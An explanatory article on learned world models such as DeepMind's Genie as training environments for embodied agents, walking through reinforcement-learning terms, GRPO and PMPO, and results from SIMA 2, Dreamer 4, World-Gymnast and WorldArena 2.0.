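# Learned world models such as Genie as training grounds for embodied agents

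## What is a learned world model, and why train agents in one?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next, based on what has happened so far and what an agent does. Each prediction feeds into the next, so a person can press a key, or a robot's control program can send a command, and the model will generate the next moment in response. Most current models generate it as video. The best known are the four versions of Genie, which Google DeepMind announced between February 2024 and October 2026. DeepMind hopes to use these generated worlds to train embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act from inside an environment, such as robots, self-driving cars and video game characters.

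### Environments, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and observing the results. Suppose a robot arm has to learn to open a kitchen drawer. Its *environment* is everything outside its control program, including the drawer, its runners, the counter and the light in the room. Several times a second, the robot sends an *action*, a small command such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left, and receives an *observation*, usually a camera image. The image shows only part of the environment's *state*, which also includes things a camera can't see, such as the friction in the runners or the spoons inside the closed drawer. The *policy* is the part of the robot that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. One attempt, from the arm's starting position to success or a time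 limit, is a *rollout*. A *reward* is a number that scores the rollout, say 1 if the drawer ends up open and 0 if not.

Training then means running many rollouts and adjusting the policy so that it more often picks the actions that came before high rewards. In early rollouts, the arm hits the counter, closes its gripper on nothing, or pulls the handle off. A gentler alternative is imitation learning, in which the policy copies recorded demonstrations and needs no reward.

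In *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey of the field, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) formalize these ingredients as a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a reward function, and a transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A world model is a learned substitute for the transition function and generally does not supply the reward. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) note in *Genie 3* that their system receives the agent's actions but not its goal. A Genie world can show a drawer sliding open, but it does not represent that opening the drawer was the task, so a person or a separate reward model (a network that judges rollouts) has to score the result.

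### Who writes the rules

In a programmed simulator, people write the rules. A physics engine contains equations for gravity, contact and friction, but before an agent can practise on the drawer, somebody has to build the drawer's geometry, set its mass and friction coefficient, and write the test for success. Some of that work has to be repeated for a different kitchen, though libraries of ready-made objects and scripts that shuffle layouts reduce it. The benefit is that the simulator stores the state explicitly. If the drawer is fourteen centimetres open and a spoon lies at certain coordinates, the spoon will still be there if the arm turns away for an hour.

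A learned world model gets its rules from recordings. Training adjusts the network until the frames it predicts resemble the frames that came next in real footage, so nobody has to enter a friction coefficient. A sentence or a picture is then enough to create a new kitchen. The Decoder reports DeepMind's view that agents could use Genie 3 to train in open-ended scenarios without anyone programming all the physics in advance. A model can also learn behavior that is laborious to program. For example, *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that a robot version of the first Genie learned from video how a bag of chips deforms when a gripper handles it.

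What the model keeps from one frame to the next is quite different, though. Liu and colleagues give the general form:

$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

The next observation is a sample from a learned distribution that depends on the current action $a_t$, on any extra condition $c_t$ such as a text prompt, and on the history $H_t$ of earlier observations, actions and conditions. The formula has no variable for the spoon, only earlier frames in which it was visible. If the arm shuts the drawer and those frames drop out of the history the model can use, the drawer may contain a fork, or nothing, when it is reopened. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *4th December 2024*, described an extreme case in Oasis, a learned imitation of the game Minecraft, where a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground then found a brand new world around them.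 Liu and colleagues point to a related defect in many models, which update only what is in view, so a pan on the stove behind the camera does not come to the boil.

Errors also accumulate, because the model generates each frame partly from the frames it has already generated. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this makes frame-by-frame generation a harder technical problem than producing a whole video at once.

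Learned world models replace the labour of building scenes with the computing needed to train the model and then generate every frame. Bruce and colleagues trained the final Genie model on 256 of Google's specialised chips, and it generated about one frame per second. Genie 3 generates 24, which is fast enough for a person to play, but an hour of practice in one world still takes an hour. A physics engine can often run much faster than real time.

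### Pixels or a compact internal state

Genie and similar models generate images, but other world models do not. Liu and colleagues distinguish pixel-level prediction, usually built on a large pretrained video model, from the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts in a latent space, a compact list of numbers that the network learns to use in place of the image. They also mention systems such as Marble that construct an explicit three-dimensional scene.

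To simulate the drawer, a pixel model has to redraw the wood grain and the shadow under the handle in every frame. A latent model can in principle ignore the grain and keep only what helps prediction, such as how far the drawer has moved. That saves computing, and a policy can learn directly from the compact numbers. However, a person cannot watch what happens in a latent model, and a robot policy that expects camera images has to be adapted to use it. A pixel model works with any agent that reads images, and its output can go straight to a human reviewer or a reward model. But it can use its capacity on scenery and still get the contact between gripper and handle wrong. These comparisons are inferred from the models' design rather than measured on agents.

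The distinction between pixel-generating models and JEPA models is less sharp than it sounds, because Genie 2 also predicts in a compressed code. One network compresses the video frames, a second predicts the next compressed frame, and a decoder turns that prediction back into a picture. Genie 2 still counts as a pixel-generating model because its code is designed to reproduce the image, which a JEPA model never has to do.

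### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Earlier world models generally needed video paired with the actions behind it, such as a game's frames along with the button presses. Internet video almost never has such labels. Bruce and colleagues trained Genie 1 on 30,000 hours of internet footage of two-dimensional platform games, without action labels, and the system learned to infer the actions. During training, an encoder network receives the earlier frames and the next one, and compresses them into one of eight codes. A decoder must then rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and that code alone. Since the decoder already has the earlier frames, the code is most useful if it captures what changed, and in a platform game the player causes much of the change. After training, the user supplies the code instead. Users don't know beforehand what each code does, but it has much the same effect in every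 scene, and Bruce and colleagues compare finding out to learning the buttons on an unfamiliar controller.

Genie 1 starts from an image, which can be a photograph or a child's sketch. Bruce and colleagues report that it can "hallucinate unrealistic futures" (generate events that the real environment would not produce), that it is slow, and that its short memory makes it hard to keep a world consistent.

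Genie 2 followed in December 2024 with three-dimensional worlds and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) disclose only that they trained it on a large video dataset. It too starts from a single image, and DeepMind mostly used images that another model had generated from text. The researchers don't formally list the model's limits, but they describe the work as early-stage and include outtakes in which a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing, and a character on a snowboarding slope does parkour instead of snowboarding. The clips came from the full model, and a version fast enough to play live produced lower-quality images.

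In August 2025, Genie 3 made it possible to start a world from text alone, and it ran live at 720p resolution. Parker-Holder and Fruchter do not say what data it was trained on. Their list of limits is more specific than before: the model struggles with several independent agents in one scene, cannot reproduce real places with geographic accuracy, and often renders legible text only if the prompt contains it. The most serious limit for training agents is the "limited action space", because an agent in Genie 3 mainly moves around. A user can type events that change the world, but the agent does not perform them, so a typed instruction might open a drawer without teaching the agent how to pull one.

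DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, as The Indian Express reported, and first opened it to a small group of testers. It accepts text, images, keyboard and mouse input, and it adds sound and free-form text edits while the world runs. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, describes how the company's Gemini models interpret prompts and plan sequences of events, but it doesn't identify a training dataset. The page repeats most of Genie 3's limits, which concern other agents, real places and text. It also warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around a scene. An agent learning to find a spoon in a drawer needs object permanence, because the spoon must still be there when the drawer is opened again.

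### How long a generated world holds together

Reports of how long each version lasts mix up the maximum length of a session, how long the picture stays coherent within it, and how long after something goes out of view the model can still bring it back.

| Version | Length of interaction or consistency | Memory of earlier frames | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | no figure in minutes | 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of footage at its training rate | Bruce and colleagues |
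| Genie 2 | up to a minute, most examples 10 to 20 seconds | recovers some things that left the view; no figure | Parker-Holder and colleagues |
| Genie 3 | "a few minutes" | about one minute | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 in the public prototype | 60-second cap | no separate figure | Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie* |
| Genie 4 | "a few minutes" | no figure | Google DeepMind |

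Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* described the one-minute figure for Genie 2 as a theoretical ceiling and said hallucinations often began much earlier.

The Indian Express reported that Genie 4 stays consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. This conflicts with DeepMind's account of Genie 3, whose worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter. Two minutes is, however, double two other figures for Genie 3: the one-minute reach of its visual memory, and the one-minute cap on sessions in Project Genie, the public prototype that Google opened to subscribers in January 2026. The newspaper does not explain which it meant. Its comparisons also call for some caution, since the same article puts the launch of Genie 3 "nearly a year" before Genie 4 when the gap was almost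 fifteen months. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page does not give a two-minute figure, and it describes session length with the same phrase used for Genie 3. The safest reading is that sessions of both models last a few minutes by DeepMind's description, and that either the memory or the permitted session length may have increased from one minute to two.

For training, memory is probably the tighter constraint. An attempt at the drawer takes perhaps twenty seconds, which fits into a minute. Emptying a dishwasher takes longer, and by the time the robot returned to a cupboard with more plates, the model might have lost track of what was in it.

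### The case for generated training worlds

DeepMind's main argument for training agents in learned world models is the variety of environments they can provide. Parker-Holder and colleagues write that a shortage of rich and diverse training environments has long held back general embodied agents, and they propose Genie 2 as a way to create a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds" (a curriculum is the choice and order of environments an agent trains on). The model can also generate different videos from the same starting frame when given different actions, so an agent could find out what would have happened had it acted differently. Anyone can write an endless number of prompts, but what happens in the resulting worlds is still limited by what the model learned from its training video. For example, drawers may slide in the same unrealistic way in a thousand different kitchens.

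Safety is the second reason. A robot that pulls off a handle in a simulated world breaks nothing real. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, its product page for Genie 3, makes the same point about autonomous vehicles, which could train on realistic scenarios "in a completely safe setting". Safe training does not establish whether the vehicle will behave safely on a road afterwards.

Another reason to train agents in a learned world model is that robots gather experience slowly, in real time, on hardware that wears out. For the robot version of Genie 1, Bruce and colleagues used about 130,000 demonstrations, another 209,000 recorded robot episodes and some simulated data, while their platform-game dataset held 6.8 million video clips after filtering. If a model can learn how the world responds from unlabelled video, the amount of practice available to agents no longer depends on how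 many robots a laboratory owns. Bruce and colleagues suggest that Genie "may hold the key to unlocking unlimited data" for the next generation of agents.

The four announcements demonstrate much less than this. Bruce and colleagues trained and tested an agent, but not inside a generated world. They took videos of expert play in CoinRun, a simple platform game, labelled them with the eight codes using Genie's action-inferring network, and trained a policy to imitate the experts. With as few as 200 labelled expert examples to translate codes into real button presses, the policy solved as many levels as one that had the true actions from the start. That is good evidence that the codes have consistent meanings. Bruce and colleagues leave training agents in generated worlds to "one day".

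DeepMind placed SIMA, an agent it had already trained to follow instructions in video games, into worlds generated by Genie 2 and Genie 3 and told it, for example, to open the blue door or the red one. The clips show SIMA doing so, which establishes that an agent can act in these worlds from images alone, a precondition for training there. DeepMind's announcements include no success rates and report no learning. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe their exercise as a test of compatibility "for future agent training", though SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, has since practised in generated worlds.

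Genie 4's launch page lists robotics as a future application. In its example, Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation draws them. Google DeepMind calls this "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But the captions are not motor commands. In the drawer example, the language model would describe the drawer opening and Genie 4 would draw it, without a policy having to find the handle.

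## How does an agent learn inside a generated world?

When an agent practices in a generated world, the world model generates what the agent sees, a reward model scores each attempt, and a learning rule uses the scores to update the agent's policy.

### One pass through the training loop

A rollout, or simulated attempt at a task, begins with a frame and an instruction such as "open the top drawer". The frame could be a photograph of a real kitchen, a still from a recording, or an image generated from a text prompt. The policy takes the frame and instruction as input and outputs an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres towards the handle. The world model uses the frame and the action to generate the next frame, which should show the gripper two centimetres closer. The policy then chooses its next action from that new frame. If it acts five times a second, a twenty-second attempt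 consists of a hundred of these steps.

Many video models cannot respond to an agent's actions as it takes them. In their survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate passive prediction, where a model continues a video, from action-conditioned rollout and from closed-loop interaction, where each action can depend on the frame before it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) compared learned imitations of Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, but had to leave MineWorld out of their tests with human players because its faster mode needs the player's actions in advance.

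A model like Genie does not store whether the drawer is open, so designers must decide how a rollout ends. They can stop it after a fixed number of frames or train a network to recognise an open drawer. A short frame limit also ends the rollout before the generated kitchen becomes inconsistent.

The reward model then receives the finished video and the instruction, and returns a score, here 1 or 0. (Some reward models score every frame instead.) The learning rule then updates the policy, usually without changing the world model. Common learning rules need only the actions the policy took, the probabilities it gave them, and the scores. They don't need access to the world model's internals, so a robotics group could in principle train a policy in a world model that another company runs on its own servers.

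### Imitation, reinforcement learning and testing

Generated rollouts have three main uses. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes using world models to supply extra demonstrations, to serve as environments for reinforcement learning, and to evaluate policies. All three uses can start from the same batch of rollouts, say eight attempts at the drawer, of which three succeed.

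With imitation, the designers keep the three successes and train the policy to reproduce the actions in them, as if a person had demonstrated them. This is simple, but it throws away the information in the five failures. For example, the gripper may have closed too early in four of them.

Reinforcement learning uses all eight attempts, making the actions from the successful ones more likely and the actions from the failed ones less likely. World-Gymnast, which trains robot policies in generated video, works this way.

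Testing doesn't change the policy. Three successes in eight attempts give an estimated success rate of 37.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%, so a developer would need far more attempts to compare this rate with another policy's. Google DeepMind's clips of SIMA in Genie worlds were a small example of this kind of testing.

Errors in the world model probably do more damage in training than in testing. If generated drawers slide open too easily, a test comparing two policies would inflate both success rates, but the better policy might still score higher. A policy trained on those drawers would adapt to them and might never learn to pull hard enough to open a stiff one.

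### How group-relative policy optimization turns scores into learning

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning rule that became popular for training language models and also suits generated worlds. The policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The result of that comparison is the attempt's *advantage*:

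$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores.

In the drawer example, the eight scores are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.875. Dividing by seven (one less than the group size, the usual convention for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.52. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.52, or about +1.21, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.52, or about −0.72. The eight advantages add up to zero, so GRPO rewards an attempt only for being better than the policy's other attempts at the same task.

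The advantage then acts as a weight on every action in the attempt. GRPO adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of actions in attempt $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the new policy gives to an action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The clip function limits how much a single batch can change the policy. For example, suppose the old policy moved the gripper left with probability 0.10 at some moment in a successful attempt. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising this probability to 0.12 increases $J$, but raising it further adds nothing. In a failed attempt, the same action gains nothing from falling below 0.08. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far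 from the policy that training started with.

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same weight, whether or not it helped. If the arm bumps the counter and then opens the drawer, the bump becomes more likely too. Over many groups this should average out, since bumps will also appear in failures. Errors by the reward model are more serious, because a failed attempt scored as a success is reinforced as much as a real success.

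GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, because every score then equals the mean. A policy that opens the drawer 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 85% of groups. A single success in a group gets an advantage of about +2.47, twice that in the example above, but most of the computation is still wasted. Designers therefore need tasks that the policy can already do some of the time.

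Generated worlds make it easy to set up groups of attempts that share a starting point. With a physical robot, someone has to close the drawer and reposition the arm before each of the eight attempts in a group, and the starting points will never be identical. A world model can restart from the same frame as often as needed. But it generates each frame by sampling, so two attempts with identical actions can end differently, and some of the difference between scores is due to chance.

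### SIMA 2: practice in Genie 3 worlds

Google DeepMind built SIMA 2, the successor to SIMA, from its Gemini language model. The agent receives only the screen image and acts through a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, SIMA Team (2025) first trained it in video games and research simulators, all with programmed rules. Most of the data came from people playing, sometimes in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic success checks. The agent needed this training, since two standard Gemini models without it completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the training environments.

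SIMA Team then used one Gemini model to propose instructions that SIMA 2 could probably carry out from where it was. Another Gemini-based model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covers both whether the agent completed the task and how directly. An agent that wanders around the kitchen before opening the drawer scores lower than one that goes straight to it. SIMA Team chose the rubric's wording by comparing the resulting scores with people's preferences between pairs of videos from a small set of recordings.

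Finally, SIMA Team trains the agent on the scored attempts. The team does not name the learning rule, so it is unclear whether low-scoring attempts push the policy away from bad behaviour, as in GRPO, or are given little or no weight in training.

SIMA 2 first practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, the agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours. However, the same model gave both these scores and the ones the agent had trained on, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model rewards rather than doing the tasks better.

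A second ASKA experiment provides a better check. Gemini proposed tasks that concentrated on the agent's weaknesses, including the crafting menu, which looks quite different from the menus in the training games. People then instructed the agent through a new game. Within an hour, it built a shelter, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so this result depends less on Gemini's judgement.

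SIMA Team then used the same method in worlds generated by Genie 3. They trained the agent on tasks in urban worlds and tested it on different tasks in natural worlds. Most tasks involved finding an object, such as a lollipop in a candy store during training or a red mushroom during testing. These tasks suit Genie 3's limited action space, which Hafner and colleagues describe as camera movements and one generic "interact" button.

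Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also did better than the original on most of the natural test tasks. SIMA Team plot the scores task by task, but give neither a typical size for the gain on the test tasks nor an overall success rate. A gain of 25 points could turn a failure into a success, as from 30 to 55, or make an existing success cleaner, as from 60 to 85.

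Genie 3 generated both the training worlds and the test worlds, and no physical robot was involved. The experiment therefore measured whether practice in one type of generated scenery improves performance in another, which it did for most tasks. If Genie 3's cities and forests are unrealistic in the same ways, the agent could have benefited from learning those flaws, and this test would not have detected it. SIMA Team also did not compare practice in Genie 3 with the same amount of extra practice in ordinary video games, so the results do not show that generated worlds are a better place to practise.

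SIMA Team fairly describe the experiment as a "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning within a universal world model. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University who did not help develop SIMA 2, found the agent interesting and was open-minded about its value for robotics, but he pointed out that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. DeepMind has since said that Genie 4's worlds could also train agents such as SIMA, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, but this is a possible use rather than a demonstrated result.

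### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, went further than SIMA Team in one respect by training their agent, Dreamer 4, inside a world model and then testing it in the environment that the model imitates. That environment is Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 could not practise in the game itself, so it had to learn from 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, which OpenAI had earlier recorded with every action logged.

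Training had three stages. In the first, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on the recordings. Like Genie 2, it predicts compressed frames.

In the second stage, the researchers extended the same network to choose actions and predict rewards for 20 separate tasks. It learned to choose actions by imitating the contractors, and to predict rewards from events that the game had logged, such as crafting a pickaxe. The policy can use everything in the world model, but the world model does not receive the task, because it might then learn that diamonds tend to appear whenever the task is to mine one. Hafner and colleagues also did not train the world model's predictions only on successful recordings, because that would have made the generated worlds too optimistic.

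In the third stage, called imagination training, the agent practised in the world model, which stayed frozen. Each rollout started from a moment in the recordings and continued with generated frames and the policy's own actions. Dreamer 4 started only one rollout from each moment, so it could not compare a group of rollouts as GRPO does. Instead, another part of the network estimated how much reward to expect from each state. An action's advantage was positive if the outcome was at least as good as this estimate and negative otherwise.

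The learning rule, PMPO, then uses only the sign of each advantage and ignores its size. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a\mid s) - \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a\mid s) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

The first term makes actions with negative advantages ($D^-$) less likely, and the second makes actions with positive advantages ($D^+$) more likely. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the two sets count equally, however many actions each contains. The third term, with $\beta$ at 0.3, penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy trained by imitation. This keeps the agent fairly close to how the contractors played.

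Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. The table compares the agent with two others that learned only by imitation. One used Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, and the other was Dreamer 4 before the third stage.

| Item obtained | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagination training | Dreamer 4 after imagination training |
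|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of practice in the generated world. Practice made no real difference to the easy items, which the agent could already obtain by copying people. For the iron pickaxe, it raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time in successful episodes from 17 minutes to about 13. Hafner and colleagues emphasise the diamond result because no earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recordings alone, but a 0.7% success rate means seven diamonds in 1,000 hours of play.

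The world model also helped before the agent practiced in it. An agent that learned by imitation from scratch, given the same tasks but no world model, obtained an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes. Learning to predict video seems to have given Dreamer 4 a much better basis for imitation, and that accounts for more of its final success rate than practice in the generated world does.

### What Dreamer 4 needed from people

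The recordings supplied the world model, the initial policy, the rewards and the starting points for practice. People also divided the task into a fixed list of 25 steps, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds, which Dreamer 4 followed during the test. A version of the agent that learned by imitation on top of the world model obtained an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task instructions like these, and in 0.1% without them.

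An earlier agent, Dreamer 3, learned without human data. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by playing for 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours, and every agent trained on the game found diamonds. The comparison with Dreamer 4 is imperfect because Dreamer 3 could craft items with a simplified command, while Dreamer 4 had to use the game's menus with a mouse. Still, it illustrates a choice that robot designers also face. An agent that practises in the real environment can find out where its world model is wrong, but its early mistakes there can cause damage. Learning only from recordings avoids that damage but gives the agent no way to discover the model's errors before the final test.

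Human data with logged actions is expensive, so Hafner and colleagues tested how much of it the world model needed. They trained versions on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them the actions for only some of it. With actions for 100 hours, the model closed 85% of the gap between having no actions and having all of them on one measure of how closely generated frames matched real ones, and the whole gap on another. When they withheld all the actions from two regions of the game that look very different from the main one, the model still closed about 76% to 80% of the gap there. They did not train agents in these versions, so how well an agent would learn in them is unknown.

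Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in each of several world models of Minecraft. The person could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's world model but only five in the larger version of Oasis, which often generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time. Hafner and colleagues write that it is "far from a full clone of the game".

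Hafner and colleagues also trained a version of the world model on 180 hours of robot recordings. People could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects, flip over a bowl and move a towel. The researchers did not train a robot policy in this version.

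## Do skills learned in generated worlds work on real robots?

Several groups have trained robot policies in generated worlds and then run them on physical arms. In most tests, practice in a generated world raised the real success rate, which rose from under 10% to more than 70% on two tasks. But the tests are small, and some policies that worked in simulation failed at nearly everything on hardware.

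Genie plays no part in the main experiments. Their world models learned from recordings of robot arms and take motor commands as input.

### World-Gymnast

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, tested whether a policy works better on a real robot after practising in generated video than after copying demonstrations or practising in a programmed simulator. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which is a policy built on a large pretrained model that takes in images and an instruction and outputs actions. They first trained it to imitate BridgeData V2, recordings of a small robot arm doing kitchen and tabletop tasks. The resulting policy was both the starting point for further training and the baseline.

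The generated world came from WorldGym, a video model with about 600 million parameters trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many robots. The policy outputs five actions at a time, each consisting of seven numbers that set the gripper's position, its orientation and whether it is open. WorldGym generates the resulting frames, using at most the last 20 frames as context, and each attempt lasts at most 40 steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, then receives every third frame and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The prompt includes a warning that the video is generated and may contain artifacts.

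Sharma and colleagues updated the policy with GRPO in groups of eight attempts, as in the drawer example above. They dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and skipped any group in which all attempts had the same score. They also made the policy's choices more random so that attempts would differ. Training took one to two days on four Nvidia H200 processors.

The policy trained on 17 tabletop tasks, such as lifting a battery or putting an eggplant into a pot. The researchers ran the real-world test on four other tasks at AutoEval, a public test station where a robot arm attempts a task and a separate policy resets the scene. Each policy made five sets of ten attempts per task.

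For comparison, they trained the same starting policy by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a programmed simulator that imitates the Bridge robot and includes copies of all four test tasks. They also tried imitation learning inside the generated world. They ran the starting policy for as many simulated steps as in the reinforcement learning run, used a vision-language model to pick out the successful attempts, and then trained the policy on an equal mix of these and the original recordings. The table gives success rates on the real robot, with standard errors.

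| Real task | Starting policy (imitation only) | Imitation plus generated successes | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

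Averaged over the four tasks, the policy trained in the world model succeeded 67.5% of the time, against 45% for SIMPLER and 28.5% for the starting policy. The paper's headline 18-fold improvement comes from the blue sink, where successes rose from about 2 in 50 to 36 in 50. The standard errors measure variation between batches of ten attempts, not between repeated training runs.

Closing the drawer is the exception. Practice in the world model left the success rate at 62%, while practice in SIMPLER raised it to 74%. The 12-point gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But this was the only task the starting policy could often complete in SIMPLER, so it was where practice in the simulator could help most.

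Imitating the generated successes barely helped. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this method may overfit to the generated attempts and suffer more from hallucinations and the judge's mistakes. The 17% success rate for the yellow basket is weak evidence because its error is as large as the rate itself. Three batches of ten would produce that result if one batch had five successes and the others had none.

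### How fair was the comparison with the programmed simulator?

The policy trained in SIMPLER had a clear advantage in practising on copies of the test tasks. However, the starting policy rarely completed any other task in SIMPLER, which left GRPO little to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave a partial reward of 0.1 for steps such as grasping or lifting the object, and 1 for success. Because the two policies trained with different rewards as well as in different environments, the experiment cannot separate the effects.

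The starting policy did much better in the generated world, where it succeeded in 58% of attempts at the 17 training tasks from images held out of training. One likely reason is that generated video resembles the camera images the policy had learned from more closely than SIMPLER's graphics do. The generated world or its judge could also have been too lenient, though leniency alone would not produce a policy that puts an eggplant into a real sink 72% of the time.

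The result therefore shows only that a world model trained on similar recordings was a better training ground for one policy than one particular simulator, on three of four tasks. The simulator might have done as well with better graphics, or with a starting policy that could already handle its images.

### More varied practice, and practice on a single scene

Since a rollout needs only an image and a sentence, Sharma and colleagues could easily vary the training. In one variant, they used an image editor to add irrelevant objects to the starting frames for 10% of training attempts. In another, they paired half the starting frames with new instructions for objects already in the picture, such as putting the yellow corn in the red cup. A third variant added five tasks from the Bridge recordings, including folding a cloth and opening a drawer.

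In WorldGym, the basic version of World-Gymnast scored 74 ± 3%. The version with distractors scored 78 ± 2%, the one with new instructions 81 ± 1%, and the one with more tasks 81 ± 4%. The paper's introduction credits the distractors and new instructions with better performance on real robots, but these four scores don't measure that. As in SIMA 2's Genie 3 experiment, one model generated both the training and the test worlds, and a vision-language model judged success. The gain from distractors is also about the size of the statistical noise. It is still unknown whether any of the variants helps a physical arm.

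Sharma and colleagues also tried test-time training on the real robot. They gave the policy the first image and the instruction from the AutoEval tasks and let it practise in the world model before it attempted the real tasks. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100% without any new real attempts, but performance on the other tasks generally got worse, which they attribute to overfitting. A household robot trained this way might need a separate copy of its policy for each job, or some way to practise many jobs at once.

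The other idea was to correct the world model itself. The researchers recorded about 100 real attempts on each of the four tasks, continued training WorldGym on them, and then trained the policy again in the improved version. The policy's success rate at closing the drawer rose to 95%. Hou and colleagues describe several other systems that use a policy's real attempts to correct the simulator before the next round of practice. These repeated corrections remove part of the original appeal of generated worlds, because the robot has to keep collecting real-world data.

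### WorldArena 2.0: seven generated worlds and one reference

World-Gymnast tested a single world model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven in *WorldArena 2.0*, but mainly in simulation. Their reference environment was RoboTwin 2.0, a programmed simulator of two-armed robots. They recorded 3,000 attempts there and used them to adapt each world model. They trained the policy, a vision-language-action model called π0.5, first to imitate 1,000 expert demonstrations and then with GRPO in one of the generated worlds. They then measured its success in RoboTwin.

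The table shows success rates when a small network trained on the same recordings supplied the reward.

| Where the policy practised | Click a bell | Adjust a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| IRASim | 53.1% | 61.3% |
| OpenSora | 56.3% | 60.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| RoboScape | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
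| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| RoboTwin itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

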